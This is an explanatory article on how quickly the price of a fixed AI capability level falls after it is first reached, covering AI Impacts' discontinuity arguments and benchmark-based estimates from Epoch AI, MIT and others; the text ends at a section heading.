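# How quickly inference costs fall after a capability level is first reached

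## The "starting high" argument and why running costs bear on it

Inference is running a trained AI model to get outputs, such as an answer to a question or a piece of code. It comes after training, in which developers adjust the model's parameters using large amounts of data. Developers pay for training mostly once, before release, while inference costs money every time someone uses the model. Running the first model to reach a given level of ability can be expensive, but the price of that ability usually falls quickly, often to a small fraction of its initial value within a year or two.

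How quickly inference costs fall matters to forecasts about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do everything a person can do. The first AGI might cost far more to run than a person earns. How much it changes, and how soon, would then depend partly on how long it stays expensive. Running costs also bear on a claim examined by AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI progress is likely to unfold. The claim, which the group calls "starting high", is that the first AGI could begin far above all earlier systems on measures that matter to society.

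### Measuring a jump in years of progress

AI Impacts calls an advance a discontinuity when it lands far above the point that past progress would have led people to expect, and it states the size of the jump in years. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives a worked example. Suppose that the last record, five years ago, stood at 600 units, that progress had run at two units a year, and that a new machine now reaches 800. The gain of 200 units is worth 100 years at the old rate. Five years actually went by, so the discontinuity is 95 years:

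(800 − 600) / 2 − 5 = 95

For a trend that grows by a percentage each year, the same calculation uses the logarithms of the values. Subtracting the elapsed years excludes trends that stall for a century and then catch up all at once. Jumps of ten years or more count as "substantial" and jumps of a hundred years or more as "large". A researcher also judges whether each jump is "robust", meaning clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend.

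AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020) found ten events that produced large and robust jumps across 38 trends. About a third of the trends had at least one. The researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so that share is closer to an upper bound than to an estimate. A separate count, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, found discontinuities in about 4 technologies in 50.

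The method divides by the past rate of progress, so it needs at least two earlier data points and doesn't work for something wholly new. AI Impacts gives the example of Xootr scooters, whose number in the world went from zero to one on the first day of production. By this measure, that jump equals infinitely many years of progress. Every measure that starts at zero has such a jump. AI Impacts excluded these cases as common and uninteresting, and the starting-high argument begins from that exclusion.

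### The argument and AI Impacts' reply

Katja Grace (2018), in *Will AI see sudden progress?*, explained that she had begun collecting reasons to expect a jump near AGI because years of debate had changed few minds. Starting high is one of eleven such arguments in AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*. A new technology always raises the number of its kind from zero to one, which is uninteresting, but it can also make a first step on measures that matter more. The first roller coaster, for example, raised the most joy that a roller coaster had ever caused from zero to some positive amount. Historians of technology who exclude first steps from their counts know little about how large those steps tend to be. AGI might take important measures from zero to a high number, where "high" has to mean high in social impact, because a jump can't be measured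 in years of past progress if there was no past progress on that measure.

AI Impacts offers the first aeroplane as an intuitive example. It did not go far, fast or high, but it was 40 feet wide from the start, and nobody had to begin with atom-sized flying machines and work up. The Museum of Flight's *Wright 1903 Flyer Replica* lists a wingspan of 40.34 feet, and the National Air and Space Museum's *Milestones of Flight* gives the first flight as 120 feet, about three times the machine's width. The width looks less sudden given that the Wrights had flown a kite with a five-foot span in 1899 and then a series of gliders.

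Breadth has little social importance. The argument needs some reason to think that AGI would start high on things that do, and AI Impacts lists three:

- AGI would be the first member of an unusually novel class, so it is more likely than most inventions to open up measures on which nobody has yet made progress.
- Fully developed AGI would be far beyond present abilities, which may suggest that even a minimal working version would have an unusually large effect.
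- AGI may not come in versions that work but work badly. AI Impacts admits that it does not understand the basis for this well enough to relay it. It guesses that the necessary insights may be few, so that a partial version quickly becomes a full one, or that the precursors may be useless, as half a word processor is.

The group's main reply is that anything important would also show up as a jump in some broader and older measure. The group finds it hard to imagine AGI suddenly having a trait that revolutionises the economy without a sudden change in, for example, the "ability to turn resources into financial profit", which people have been improving for centuries. If no broader measure jumps, the new trait was probably not very important, which would explain why the known examples of high starts are things like wingspan.

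Another reply to the argument is that AI Impacts knew of no tendency for technologies that end up important to begin with larger jumps, though it had not searched for one specifically. Humans also have general intelligence that works despite being well short of the ideal, which counts against the idea that AGI has no functional low-quality versions.

AI Impacts concluded that no technology is likely to start high on any interesting measure, and that AGI is not especially likely to be an exception. It said it would find the argument more compelling if someone found a counterexample to its main inference, meaning a technology that started high on an interesting measure without a jump in a broader one. Historical data showing that valuable technologies tend to start high or cause discontinuities would also make the argument more compelling, as would new arguments specific to AGI.

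In *Discontinuous progress in history*, a later AI Impacts study, Grace (2020) concluded that large jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not very common. One of her cases comes close to a high start on a measure that people cared about. Aeroplanes improved gradually in speed and range from 1903, but they could not cross the Atlantic without stopping until their range reached about 1,600 miles. When Alcock and Brown crossed in 1919, they averaged around four times the speed of the record-holding liner. The broader and older measure, crossing speed by any means, also jumped by more than a century of progress, as AI Impacts' main inference would lead one to expect. The case is therefore consistent with that inference, but it weakens the confidence that interesting measures do not see high starts, since a threshold on one quality (range) held back a technology until it was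 far ahead on another (speed).

### Able, cheap or numerous

The link between starting high and running costs is an inference, because the AI Impacts passage on starting high does not discuss running costs. The inference rests on an ambiguity in the word "high", which could mean three things about a first AGI: that it can do what a person can do, that it can do so for no more than a person would be paid, or that enough copies are at work to matter to a whole economy. The first does not guarantee either of the others.

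The first transatlantic telegraph cable, another of Grace's cases, shows that a technology can be far ahead on one measure and still behind on another. In 1858 it delivered short messages days faster than the fastest ships, an advance equal to about two thousand years of earlier progress. But it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was still faster for texts of more than about 1,400 words.

AI Impacts' broader measure, the ability to turn resources into profit, already includes cost. A machine that could replace any office worker for ten billion dollars a year would be a major scientific achievement, but it would add almost nothing to anyone's profits. The ten-billion-dollar figure comes from AI Impacts' *Human-Level AI* (2014), which distinguishes AI that matches a human at any cost from AI that matches a human at human cost. The group considers the first the relevant concept for how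 people will react to such a machine, or for whether it might do harm by illicit means. Replacement of workers and very fast economic growth depend on the second. Grace (2015), in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*, added that the costly kind could plausibly arrive years before an affordable one, and that people often imagine the two arriving together because they lack words to tell them apart.

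Definitions can hide the gap. The surveys of AI experts that AI Impacts cites from 2016 and 2022 defined high-level machine intelligence as machines doing every task better *and more cheaply* than human workers. A system that did every task better but cost more than human workers would not count, so the first system that meets the definition is already cheaper than they are.

Elsewhere in its list of arguments, AI Impacts considers technology that is better but more expensive. Suppose guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets passed 500 metres a second. Manufacturers would be willing to spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to make one. Buyers would get a much better weapon at a much higher price, so bullet speed would jump but value for money would hardly change. AI Impacts calls this a theoretical argument and is unsure how well the evidence supports it. Nuclear weapons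 are consistent with the argument. They were worth about 7,000 years of progress in energy per unit of weight, but AI Impacts found no clear gain in the cost-effectiveness of explosives, though it called the evidence weak.

The same reasoning would suggest that the first AGI will be expensive, since developers who foresee the value of human-level work have reason to build it as soon as anyone will pay for it. But the gun example covers only the first sale. If the price of the same gun then fell by 90% each year, value for money would barely change at launch but rise steeply soon after. The important question is therefore how long the system stays expensive, and in 2014 AI Impacts thought it hard to say anything useful about that delay.

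The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for successful attempts, improves models mainly by letting them make use of longer outputs. He argues that this makes each use more expensive and that the extra cost persists. *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, replies that the cost of reaching any given capability level falls fast and that Ord's argument rests on limited data.

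### Scores, tokens and prices

Measuring how much cheaper an ability has become requires holding the ability fixed. Researchers usually do this with a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions or tasks, and treat some minimum score on it as the capability level. METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, describes two ways to report results, using *s*(*x*) for the score that a system reaches when it may spend *x* dollars. The first is to report the score at high spending, where extra money no longer helps much, which shows what the system is able to do. The second is to fix a target score and report the smallest *x* that reaches it, which measures cost-efficiency and is finite only if the system can reach the target at all. The launch price of a capability level is this smallest *x* on the day a system first reaches that level.

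Companies that sell access to models mostly charge by the token, a unit of text roughly the length of a short word or part of one. They quote prices in dollars per million tokens, usually with a higher price for the text the model writes than for the text the customer sends. Analysts often blend the two prices into one figure. At hypothetical prices of $3 per million tokens in and $15 per million out, a job that reads 200,000 tokens and writes 50,000 costs $0.60 plus $0.75, or $1.35. If a rival charged half as much per token but used three times as many tokens of each kind, the same job would cost about $2.03.

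List prices also differ from what buyers pay. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, assembled 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models. Zhu warns that discounts for bulk, delayed or repeated requests reduce actual payments below list prices by amounts that outsiders cannot observe. One model in the data had three different prices in its launch month, depending on the source.

The price a company charges for using a model also differs from the company's cost of running it, which includes chips and electricity. The price adds a profit margin to that cost, or subtracts a loss the company has chosen to bear. *The Price of Progress* (2025), a study of what it has cost to run benchmarks, attributes falling prices to economic forces as well as to better hardware and more efficient algorithms. The distinction between price and cost matters for forecasting because a company can cut its margin only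 so far, while engineering gains can keep accumulating.

### Converting between rates of decline

Estimates of the fall in price use different units. The simplest to compare is the annual fall factor, the number by which the price of a fixed capability level is divided each year. A factor of 10× means the price falls to a tenth of its starting level in a year.

If a price falls 47% per quarter, 53% of it remains after each quarter. Compounded over four quarters, the price falls by a factor of (1/0.53)⁴, or about 13. This matches the headline rate that David Roodman and Lynette Bye gave for Epoch AI in September 2026.

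Economists tend to prefer log points, differences in the natural logarithm of the price, because these add up from year to year. Raising *e* (about 2.718) to the number of log points converts them to a factor. Zhu's September 2026 version reported a fall of 0.73 log points a year, or about 2.1×. A November revision lowered the figure to 0.51, or about 1.7×. Other writers give a halving time. If it is *h* months, the annual factor is 2 to the power 12/*h*.

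| Rate as stated | Annual fall factor | Fall over one year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47% a quarter | 12.7× | 92% | 3.3 months |
| 10× a year | 10× | 90% | 3.6 months |
| 0.73 log points a year | 2.1× | 52% | 11.4 months |
| 0.51 log points a year | 1.7× | 40% | 16.3 months |

The rates of 13× and 2.1× a year both come from work on AI prices published in the same month, and most of the gap between them comes from differences in what each author measured. Which rate applies makes a large difference to how long a first human-level system would cost more than a person. Suppose that one launches at a hundred times a competent person's wage. If its cost fell at a steady 13× a year, it would reach wage parity, where it costs the same as paying the person for the same work, in under two years. At 2.1× a year, it would take more than six.

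## How the price of a fixed benchmark score is measured

To estimate how fast prices fall, researchers usually pick a benchmark score, find the cheapest model that reaches it at each date, and calculate the factor by which that lowest price falls each year. Published estimates still range from under 2× to 900×, largely because researchers have chosen different scores, periods and definitions of price.

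### Following the cheapest model

In March 2025 Epoch AI published a detailed application of the procedure, along with the prices behind it. The steps are:

1. Choose a benchmark and a minimum score. Epoch AI used each score that set a new record when a model first reached it.
2. List the models that score at least that much, with their prices and release dates. A later price cut counts as a new entry with its own date.
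3. Go through the list in order of date and keep a model only if it costs less than every earlier model on the list.
4. Plot the natural logarithm of the remaining prices against time and fit a straight line. If the line drops by *b* log points a year, the annual fall factor is *e* to the power *b*.

A straight line on a logarithmic scale means the price falls by the same percentage every year. Epoch AI also tried a model in which the price falls by the same dollar amount every year, but it fit the data much worse.

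"Price" means a blended price per million tokens, weighted three parts input to one part output. Where a developer sells access to its own model, Epoch AI used the developer's price. Some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, without selling access themselves. For those models, Epoch AI used the median of other companies' prices.

One result starts with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and which scored 33% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. There was no GPQA score for the original version, so Epoch AI used the score of a June 2023 update that had performed similarly on other tests. In the 21 months after GPT-4's release, five more models in turn became the cheapest way to score at least 33%.

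| Cheapest model | Date | GPQA Diamond score | Price per million tokens | Price on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 33% | $37.50 | $53.03 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | 50% | $15.00 | $4.68 |
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | 36% | $6.00 | $1.49 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 33% | $0.50 | $1.38 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | May 2024 | 39% | $0.13 | $0.70 |
| Phi 4 | December 2024 | 53% | $0.12 | $0.08 |

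The cost fell by a factor of about 312 in the 1.75 years between the first price and the last, or about 27× a year (312 to the power 1/1.75). The fitted line gives about 40× a year, the figure Epoch AI reported.

The two figures differ because the price fell unevenly. It dropped by a factor of 2.5 in the first eight months, by a factor of more than 100 in the next six, and hardly at all in the last seven. The sharp drop in the middle makes the fitted straight line steeper, so it starts at $53, well above what GPT-4 cost, and ends at $0.08, below what Phi 4 cost.

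A projection from a launch price depends on which figure is used. Dividing GPT-4's actual price by 40 each year would put the price in December 2024 at about $0.06, half of what the cheapest model then cost. The fit also uses only six prices, and without Phi 4 it would have given about 75× a year.

The procedure sets a minimum score, so some models in the table scored much higher than GPT-4, including Phi 4, by 20 points. The measured price is an upper bound because a model built to score only 33% might have cost even less.

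### Why the fastest rates are weak evidence

Epoch AI repeated the measurement on six benchmarks, covering general knowledge, science, coding, two levels of mathematics, and people's preferences between chatbots. It reported a trend for each score that at least four models had in turn been the cheapest to reach. Prices fell by 9× to 900× a year, with a median of 50×.

The slowest trends, at around 9× or 10× a year, track the price of matching the modest scores of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model. Each covers about a year and a half and includes at least six prices. The fastest trend, at 900× a year, is for scoring 53% on GPQA Diamond, which GPT-4o first did in May 2024, and it rests on only four models released within seven months. In that time the price fell from $7.50 to $0.12, a factor of about 63. The 900× figure extrapolates that pace to a full year.

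The 900× figure also depends heavily on one model. Phi 4, a small model from Microsoft, scored 53%, exactly the minimum needed to count. Epoch AI puts the standard error of its own scores on this test at about 3 percentage points. If Phi 4 had scored one point lower, the next models to qualify would have been DeepSeek-V3 at $0.48 and Gemini 2.0 Flash at $0.18, and a line through the resulting five prices would fall by about 150× a year.

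Some of the apparent fall in price may come from models that do better on tests than in use. Developers may accidentally train a model on benchmark questions, or use what they know about a benchmark to guide training. Either can give a cheap model a score too high for its ability, so that the price of the score falls faster than the price of the ability. Epoch AI thought the second practice had become more common since 2024, which is also when the fastest trends begin.

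When Epoch AI excluded prices from before January 2024, the median rate of decline rose from 50× to 200× a year. It took this as a sign that price falls had recently accelerated, though it was less sure that the fastest would last. An acceleration is plausible, since the price of matching GPT-4's score fell most steeply in early 2024. But excluding the earlier data also shortens the trends, and one unusually cheap model can distort a short trend more easily than a long one.

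*Welcome to LLMflation* (Appenzeller, 2024), a post for the venture capital firm a16z, gives an older estimate that is now mainly of historical interest. It tracked the price of the cheapest model that scored at least 42 on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark. That price fell from $60 per million tokens in November 2021 to $0.06 three years later, an average of 10× a year. Appenzeller warned that models could have trained on the MMLU questions and that the price decline might slow.

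### Why price per token can mislead

All these figures are prices per token, which are a fair guide to the cost of an answer only if models use similar numbers of tokens. Reasoning models use more because developers train them to write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Buyers pay for those tokens too, so a newer model can have a lower price per token and still cost more per answer.

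Most of the tokens a model generates may be hidden from the buyer. *Switchcraft* (2026), a study of how to choose the cheapest adequate model for a request, found that OpenAI's GPT-5-nano generated an average of 272 tokens per query, of which 206 were hidden reasoning. Its cost per query was therefore much higher than its very low token price suggested. Models also divide text into tokens differently. On some queries, the same prompt took about twice as many tokens for Qwen-3.5-9B as for OpenAI's models.

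A model that uses fewer tokens can still cost more to run. On *OWE-Bench* (2026), a set of long engineering tasks, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 used an average of 210.7 million tokens per attempt and cost $105, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used 88.8 million and cost $235. Fable 5.2 also had the higher average score.

Epoch AI left reasoning models out of its 2025 analysis for this reason. For six of its trends, it also checked the cost of running the whole benchmark, which had fallen at a rate similar to the price per token. The largest gap was in a trend where the benchmark cost fell 200× a year and the token price fell 400× a year. Epoch AI's rates therefore look reasonable for the models it covered, but they may not hold for the reasoning models that came later.

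A blended price that gives input three times the weight of output will overstate how fast prices fall for reasoning models. Their users pay mostly for output, and Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues at MIT found in 2025 that input prices were falling almost twice as fast as output prices.

The remedy is to measure the cost of running the whole test. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months*, a post on the forum LessWrong, did this for two coding benchmarks. Matching GPT-4's score on one of them, a set of 19 unusual machine-learning tasks, cost about $0.60 a task with GPT-4 itself and later about $0.0014 with an open-weight model. Halving every two months is a 64-fold fall per year, so pricing whole tests does not always produce a low rate of decline.

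### Estimating the fall across all scores at once

The same MIT group priced whole tests on a larger scale in *The Price of Progress* (November 2025, revised March 2026). They took token prices for April 2024 to November 2025 from archived web pages of Artificial Analysis, a company that tracks AI models, and the number of tokens each model used, including reasoning tokens, from Epoch AI's benchmark records. Multiplying the two gives the dollar cost of running a model through a benchmark once. Where several companies offered the same model, the group used the lowest price.

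The three benchmarks were GPQA Diamond, SWE-bench Verified (which tests software engineering), and a set of mock papers for the AIME, an American mathematics competition. GPQA Diamond had the most data, with 138 prices for 93 models, and SWE-bench Verified had the least, with 21 prices for 19 models.

The group did not fit a separate line for each score. They used one regression per benchmark, which allows for the score and the date together:

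ln(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time + error

The coefficient β₂ is the yearly change in log price for a fixed score. On GPQA Diamond it was about −1.67, so the price of a given score fell by a factor of about 5.3 (*e*^1.67) each year.

The logit of a score *Y* is ln(*Y*/(1 − *Y*)), with *Y* written as a fraction. It is 0 at 50%, 1 at about 73%, 2 at about 88% and 3 at about 95%, so a point gained near 100% raises the logit more than a point gained near 50%. The group used the logit because scores cannot go above 100% and because earlier studies had found that they follow an S-shaped curve as developers add computing power. On such a curve, each equal increase in the logit requires multiplying computing power, and so cost, by roughly the same factor.

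The group's main results include only models on the price-performance frontier, meaning those that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. A buyer who cares only about benchmark score and price would choose one of these.

| Benchmark | Annual fall factor, frontier models | 90% interval | Prices used | Annual fall factor, all models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3× | 2.4× to 11.5× | 53 | 3.8× |
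| Mock AIME | 11.7× | 5.3× to 25.9× | 42 | 7.0× |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7× | 0.68× to 32× | 13 | 1.6× |

A factor below 1 means that the price rose, so the SWE-bench interval includes the possibility that the price of a given score did not fall. Thirteen prices are too few to narrow the interval much, which is unfortunate because SWE-bench is the closest of the three benchmarks to paid work. The AIME rate is close to the 13× a year that *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) found across five benchmarks.

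Including all models lowers the rates by a factor of about 1.4 to 3. According to the group, this is because developers design many models for speed or other abilities, and those models do not look cheap on any one test. The choice of models therefore matters as much as the choice of score, and it is one reason to expect a slower fall in Zhu's index, which covers the whole market.

The main regression assumes that the price falls at the same rate at every score. The group also did an analysis without this assumption, sorting models into bands by GPQA score and tracking the price of the cheapest model in each. Prices fell by 31× a year in the highest band and 1.7× in the lowest. In the middle band, from 40% to 60%, prices dropped suddenly, so no steady trend fitted well. The group suspected that increased competition caused the drop.

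If a system launched at a hundred times a person's wage, its price would fall to that wage in about 16 months at 31× a year, or almost nine years at 1.7×. A human-level system would presumably score at the top of any scale, which suggests that the faster rate would apply. The group suggested that developers may have more ways to make a high-scoring model cheaper, such as training a small model on a large one's outputs. However, the models in the highest band had also reached their scores most recently, so it is impossible to tell from the bands alone whether prices fall faster for harder abilities or for newer ones.

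### Why the MIT rates are lower

The MIT group summarises its main rates as 5× to 10× a year, well below Epoch AI's median of 50×. It gives three reasons for the difference: it measured the price of running a whole test instead of the price per token, its data start later and miss the early years of the market, and it had almost ten times as many models per benchmark.

The first and last of these are persuasive. Reasoning models use more tokens, and a trend based on dozens of prices cannot depend on one model as the 900× trend does. The effect of the later start is harder to judge, because Epoch AI found that prices fell faster after January 2024 than before. The later start may still have played a part, since much of the large drop in the price of GPT-4's GPQA score came between February and May 2024, mostly before the MIT data begin.

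The estimated rate also depends heavily on the method. In their earlier work on token prices, Gundlach and colleagues analysed open-weight models in two ways. Prices fell 7× to 28× a year, averaging about 12×, when they tracked the cheapest model in each score band, but only 3× to 4× a year in a regression that included every model. Much of the difference between published rates can therefore come from the method, even when studies agree on prices.

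### Cost per correct answer

Both approaches treat a benchmark score as the thing that a buyer wants. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, instead priced a single correct answer. If a model's average attempt at a problem costs *C* and succeeds with probability *R*, then it will need 1/*R* attempts on average, and the expected cost of a correct answer is

*v* = *C* / *R*

A model that costs 10 cents an attempt and succeeds a quarter of the time has a cost-of-pass of 40 cents. If it never succeeds, its cost-of-pass is infinite.

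This measure can favour models with high prices per token. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, cost much more per token than GPT-4o, but the expected cost of a correct answer on the 2024 AIME was $2.85 with o1 available, against $14.01 with GPT-4o. These figures allow for human help. Erol and colleagues used an expert's estimated fee where hiring the expert would be cheaper than using the model, or where the model couldn't solve the problem. They assumed that a qualified expert almost always answers correctly.

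As new models came out between May 2024 and February 2025, the lowest available cost of reaching a fixed score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, halved about every 2.6 months, a 24.5-fold drop per year. On the AIME, it halved about every 7.1 months, a 3.2-fold drop per year. On knowledge tests and simple arithmetic, it mostly dropped sharply with the first few models and then levelled off.

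These rates are not directly comparable with the others, because cost-of-pass can fall mainly because models start solving problems that previously required a human expert, even if the problems they could already solve get no cheaper. Suppose a test has two problems and an expert charges $10 for each. A model solves the first for 10 cents but cannot solve the second, so the average cost is $5.05. If a new model halves the cost of the first problem but still cannot solve the second, the average falls by less than 3 cents. If it instead solves the second for $1 and the first still costs 10 cents, the average falls to 55 cents.

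Erol and colleagues fitted a cost curve that falls towards a floor. Their halving times apply only to the cost above that floor, so the total cost falls more slowly.

Cost-of-pass also leaves out the cost of checking answers. A buyer who pays for four attempts at 10 cents each still has to work out which one is correct. This is easy when software can test the answer, but for much professional work, checking may cost more than the attempts.

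The cost-of-pass fell mostly because of new models. Spending more on each answer rarely lowered it. One common technique, majority voting, asks a model the same question several times and takes the most frequent answer. With three or four votes, it did not lower the cost-of-pass on any of the six benchmarks.

### The best model gets more expensive

Using the best available model has become more expensive over time. The revised version of *The Price of Progress* estimates that the cost of running the record-holding model through each of the paper's three benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. Each trend is based on only five to seven record-holders, so the exact rates are very uncertain.

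The best model can become more expensive even as the price of every fixed score falls. In the following made-up example, the price of each score falls by 90% every year, but each new record takes far more computing than the last.

| Cost of running the test | First year | Second year | Third year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 50% | $10 (record) | $1 | $0.10 |
| Score of 70% | not yet possible | $50 (record) | $5 |
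| Score of 85% | not yet possible | not yet possible | $250 (record) |

Along each row, the price falls by a factor of 10 each year. Each year's new record, on the diagonal, costs five times what the previous record cost a year earlier. The new record therefore costs 50 times (10 × 5) what the previous year's record costs by then.

Some of the progress in record scores has therefore come from higher spending. In the MIT group's analysis, the record on GPQA Diamond rose 48% faster than cost-adjusted scores, so about a third of its pace was associated with higher prices. Models that cost less than a fixed amount to run were no longer improving much. The effect was much smaller on the other two benchmarks, where records rose 12% to 14% faster than cost-adjusted scores. On the AIME, a model that cost 10 cents to run could roughly match the score a $1 model had reached three months earlier.

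This pattern leaves little time to prepare for each new ability. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* (Cottier, 2025) points out that testing the newest models thoroughly might cost millions of dollars a year, but the same abilities will soon be cheap enough for many people to use. Anyone who waits for the tests to become affordable will learn what a model can do at about the time many others can run it.

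The first human-level system would hold the record score at launch, so its launch price would belong on the diagonal of the table. Today's cheap models are a poor guide to that price. The launch prices of earlier record-holders are also a poor guide if each record keeps costing several times more than the last. The annual fall factor applies only after launch.

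## How the fall slows after a level is first reached

Inference costs fall more slowly as a capability level ages. In *The plunging price of thought*, the September 2026 study behind Epoch AI's estimate of 13× a year, Roodman found that costs fall by about 75× a year when a level is first reached, but typically by only about 4.7× a year two years later. Assuming a constant 13× a year would therefore understate how quickly a costly first system becomes cheaper initially and overstate it later.

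### Finding the cheapest route to a score

The study covers five benchmarks in mathematics, the hard sciences and games of skill. They include GPQA Diamond, chess puzzles and FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Roodman estimated the lowest cost of reaching a given score on each benchmark at different dates over about three years.

Epoch AI's 2025 analysis gave each model a single score. Many newer models can vary how long they reason before answering, and longer reasoning costs more but often raises the score. According to Huxiu's *当“思考”开始像电一样便宜* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the study, Roodman therefore gives each model a curve showing the scores it reaches at different levels of spending. Overlaying the curves of all the models available on a given date shows the cheapest way to reach each score.

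For example, one model might score 70% for $1 a question and 75% for $10, while a second scores 70% for $2 and 75% for $4. The lowest price is then $1 for a score of 70%, using the first model, and $4 for 75%, using the second. If a third model scores 75% for $1, the lowest price for that score falls by a factor of four, even if the third model costs more per token than the others.

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, summarise the results as quarterly falls:

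| What the rate describes | Fall per quarter | Annual fall factor |
|---|---|---|
| All five benchmarks | 47% | 13× |
| Games | 39–43% | 7–10× |
| Mathematics | 50–52% | 16–19× |
| A newly reached level | 66% | 75× |
| The same level two years later | 32% | 4.7× |

The difference between subjects grows with time. After two years, a price that falls 7× a year has dropped 49-fold, while one that falls 19× a year has dropped 361-fold. Neither games nor mathematics problems are much like most paid work, so it is hard to say which rate would be closer to how fast the price of a human-level system would fall.

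The detailed data begin in 2023. Roodman and Bye think coarser evidence supports a similar rate of decline back to November 2021, when OpenAI made GPT-3 generally available. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) notes that the earlier figures rely partly on extrapolation. Roodman and Bye describe their numbers as reasonably representative but not exact.

Prices on individual benchmarks fell less smoothly than the averages. According to TechSpot, the cost of the FrontierMath results changed little between 2025 and 2026, then dropped sharply in mid-2026. The price of matching GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond also fell only modestly at first. In both cases the steepest fall came well after the level was first reached. The slowdown with age is an average across many levels, and a particular level can stay expensive for some time before its price drops sharply.

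### Why newer levels get cheaper faster

Roodman and Bye describe the later fall as half as fast as the early one, which is true of the quarterly percentage declines (32% later, against 66% early). The slowdown is greater in log points. The early rate of 75× a year is 4.32 log points and the later rate of 4.7× a year is 1.55, so the later fall is a little over a third as fast.

One suggested explanation is that the first company to reach a level can briefly charge a premium, which competition and better technology then reduce, quickly at first and more slowly over time. If the premium is the main reason for the fast early fall, the early rate depends on how soon a rival catches up. The only company with a human-level system could then keep its price high for longer than the average rate of decline suggests.

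There are at least three other possible explanations, which could all be true at once.

One is that the first model to reach a score tends to do so wastefully. It is often at the top of its range, where a few extra points take much more reasoning. A slightly better model can then reach the same score without that effort. In the example above, the first model needed ten times as much money to get from 70% to 75%. A successor that scored 75% for the money the first model needed to score 70% would cut the price tenfold, although it had improved by only five points at that level of spending. These savings are largest just after a level is reached, and they don't require a competitor, because the same company's next model can produce them.

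Another possible explanation is that the prices of cheap models may approach a minimum. Any model has to process the question and write at least a short answer, and developers have little reason to build a model that is only just good enough for an old and easy test. Once the smallest models on sale all pass the test, the measured price of the level can fall only as fast as the price of those models. This kind of slowdown depends directly on how cheap the level has become and only indirectly on how long ago it was first reached. If a system launched at hundreds of dollars an hour, its price would still be far above any such minimum after two years, so it might keep falling quickly for longer than the prices in Roodman's data did.

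The mix of levels in the data could also create some of the slowdown. Data that end in 2026 include prices two years after a level was reached only for levels reached by 2024, which are mostly easier than those reached since. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell much faster in their highest band of GPQA scores than in their lowest. If harder levels always get cheaper faster, averaging over many levels would make the fall appear to slow with age even if the price of each level fell at a steady rate. Comparing each level's rate of fall with its own earlier rate avoids this problem. Roodman and Bye describe the slowdown as something that tends to happen to each given level, so the mix of levels is less likely to explain all of it.

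A general slowdown in AI progress is a less likely explanation, because progress seems to have sped up. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the fastest price drops were also the most recent. In an August 2026 post, *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, CatalystNeuro used cost-per-task data from Artificial Analysis to estimate that a given level of ability cost about a thirtieth of what it had a year before, and that the decline was accelerating. Each level reaches its second year later than its first, so a general acceleration would make prices fall faster with age. If the declines slowed anyway, the effect of age may be stronger than the measured rates suggest.

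Even the later rate is high compared with other technologies. Roodman and Bye calculate that AI has been getting cheaper 18 times faster than lithium batteries, six times faster than computing and four times faster than DNA sequencing. These are ratios of logarithmic rates. Batteries became about 100 times cheaper between 1991 and 2024, a fall of 0.14 log points a year, while a price falling 13× a year falls by 2.56. At 4.7× a year, a two-year-old capability level would still be getting cheaper about 11 times faster than batteries did and more than twice as fast as DNA sequencing. The data cover different periods, however. The computing data stop in 2001, and Roodman and Bye's electricity data stop in 1973.

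### Adding up a rate that slows

The two published rates describe the start and end of a two-year period, so the total fall depends on what happens in between. The simplest assumption is that the rate, in log points a year, falls in a straight line from 4.32 to 1.55. It then drops by about 1.38 each year, and the rate at *t* years is

*r*(*t*) = 4.32 − 1.38*t*

The total fall is the area under this line. After *t* years it is

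*F*(*t*) = 4.32*t* − 0.69*t*²

log points. This is an illustration built on Roodman's two rates. Roodman did not publish this formula.

| Time since the level was first reached | Total fall, slowing rate | Total fall, constant 13× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 7× | 3.6× |
| 1 year | 38× | 13× |
| 18 months | 140× | 47× |
| 2 years | 355× | 169× |

Under the slowing rate, the price falls 38-fold in the first year and a little over 9-fold in the second. A task that cost $1,000 at launch would cost about $26 after one year and $2.80 after two. If the price instead fell 13-fold every year, the same task would cost $77 after one year and $5.90 after two.

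If the rate of decline instead shrank by the same proportion each year, it would drop more steeply at first, and the total fall after two years would be about 220-fold rather than 355-fold. There is some reason to prefer the lower figure, because it averages about 15× a year, which is closer to the 13× that Roodman found overall than the nearly 19× a year implied by a 355-fold fall. But Roodman's average could also be lower because it includes levels more than two years old, which would pull it down.

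The straight line cannot continue for long, because it would reach zero after a little over three years and then imply rising prices. If the rate instead stayed at 4.7× a year from the second year onwards, the total fall would match that of a constant 13× a year after about two years and nine months, when both would have made the level about 1,100 times cheaper. After that, the constant rate would give the lower price. Compared with the constant rate, the slowdown therefore shortens the wait for a system's launch price to fall by a factor of ten or a hundred, but lengthens the wait for a factor of ten thousand.

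### The 725-fold example

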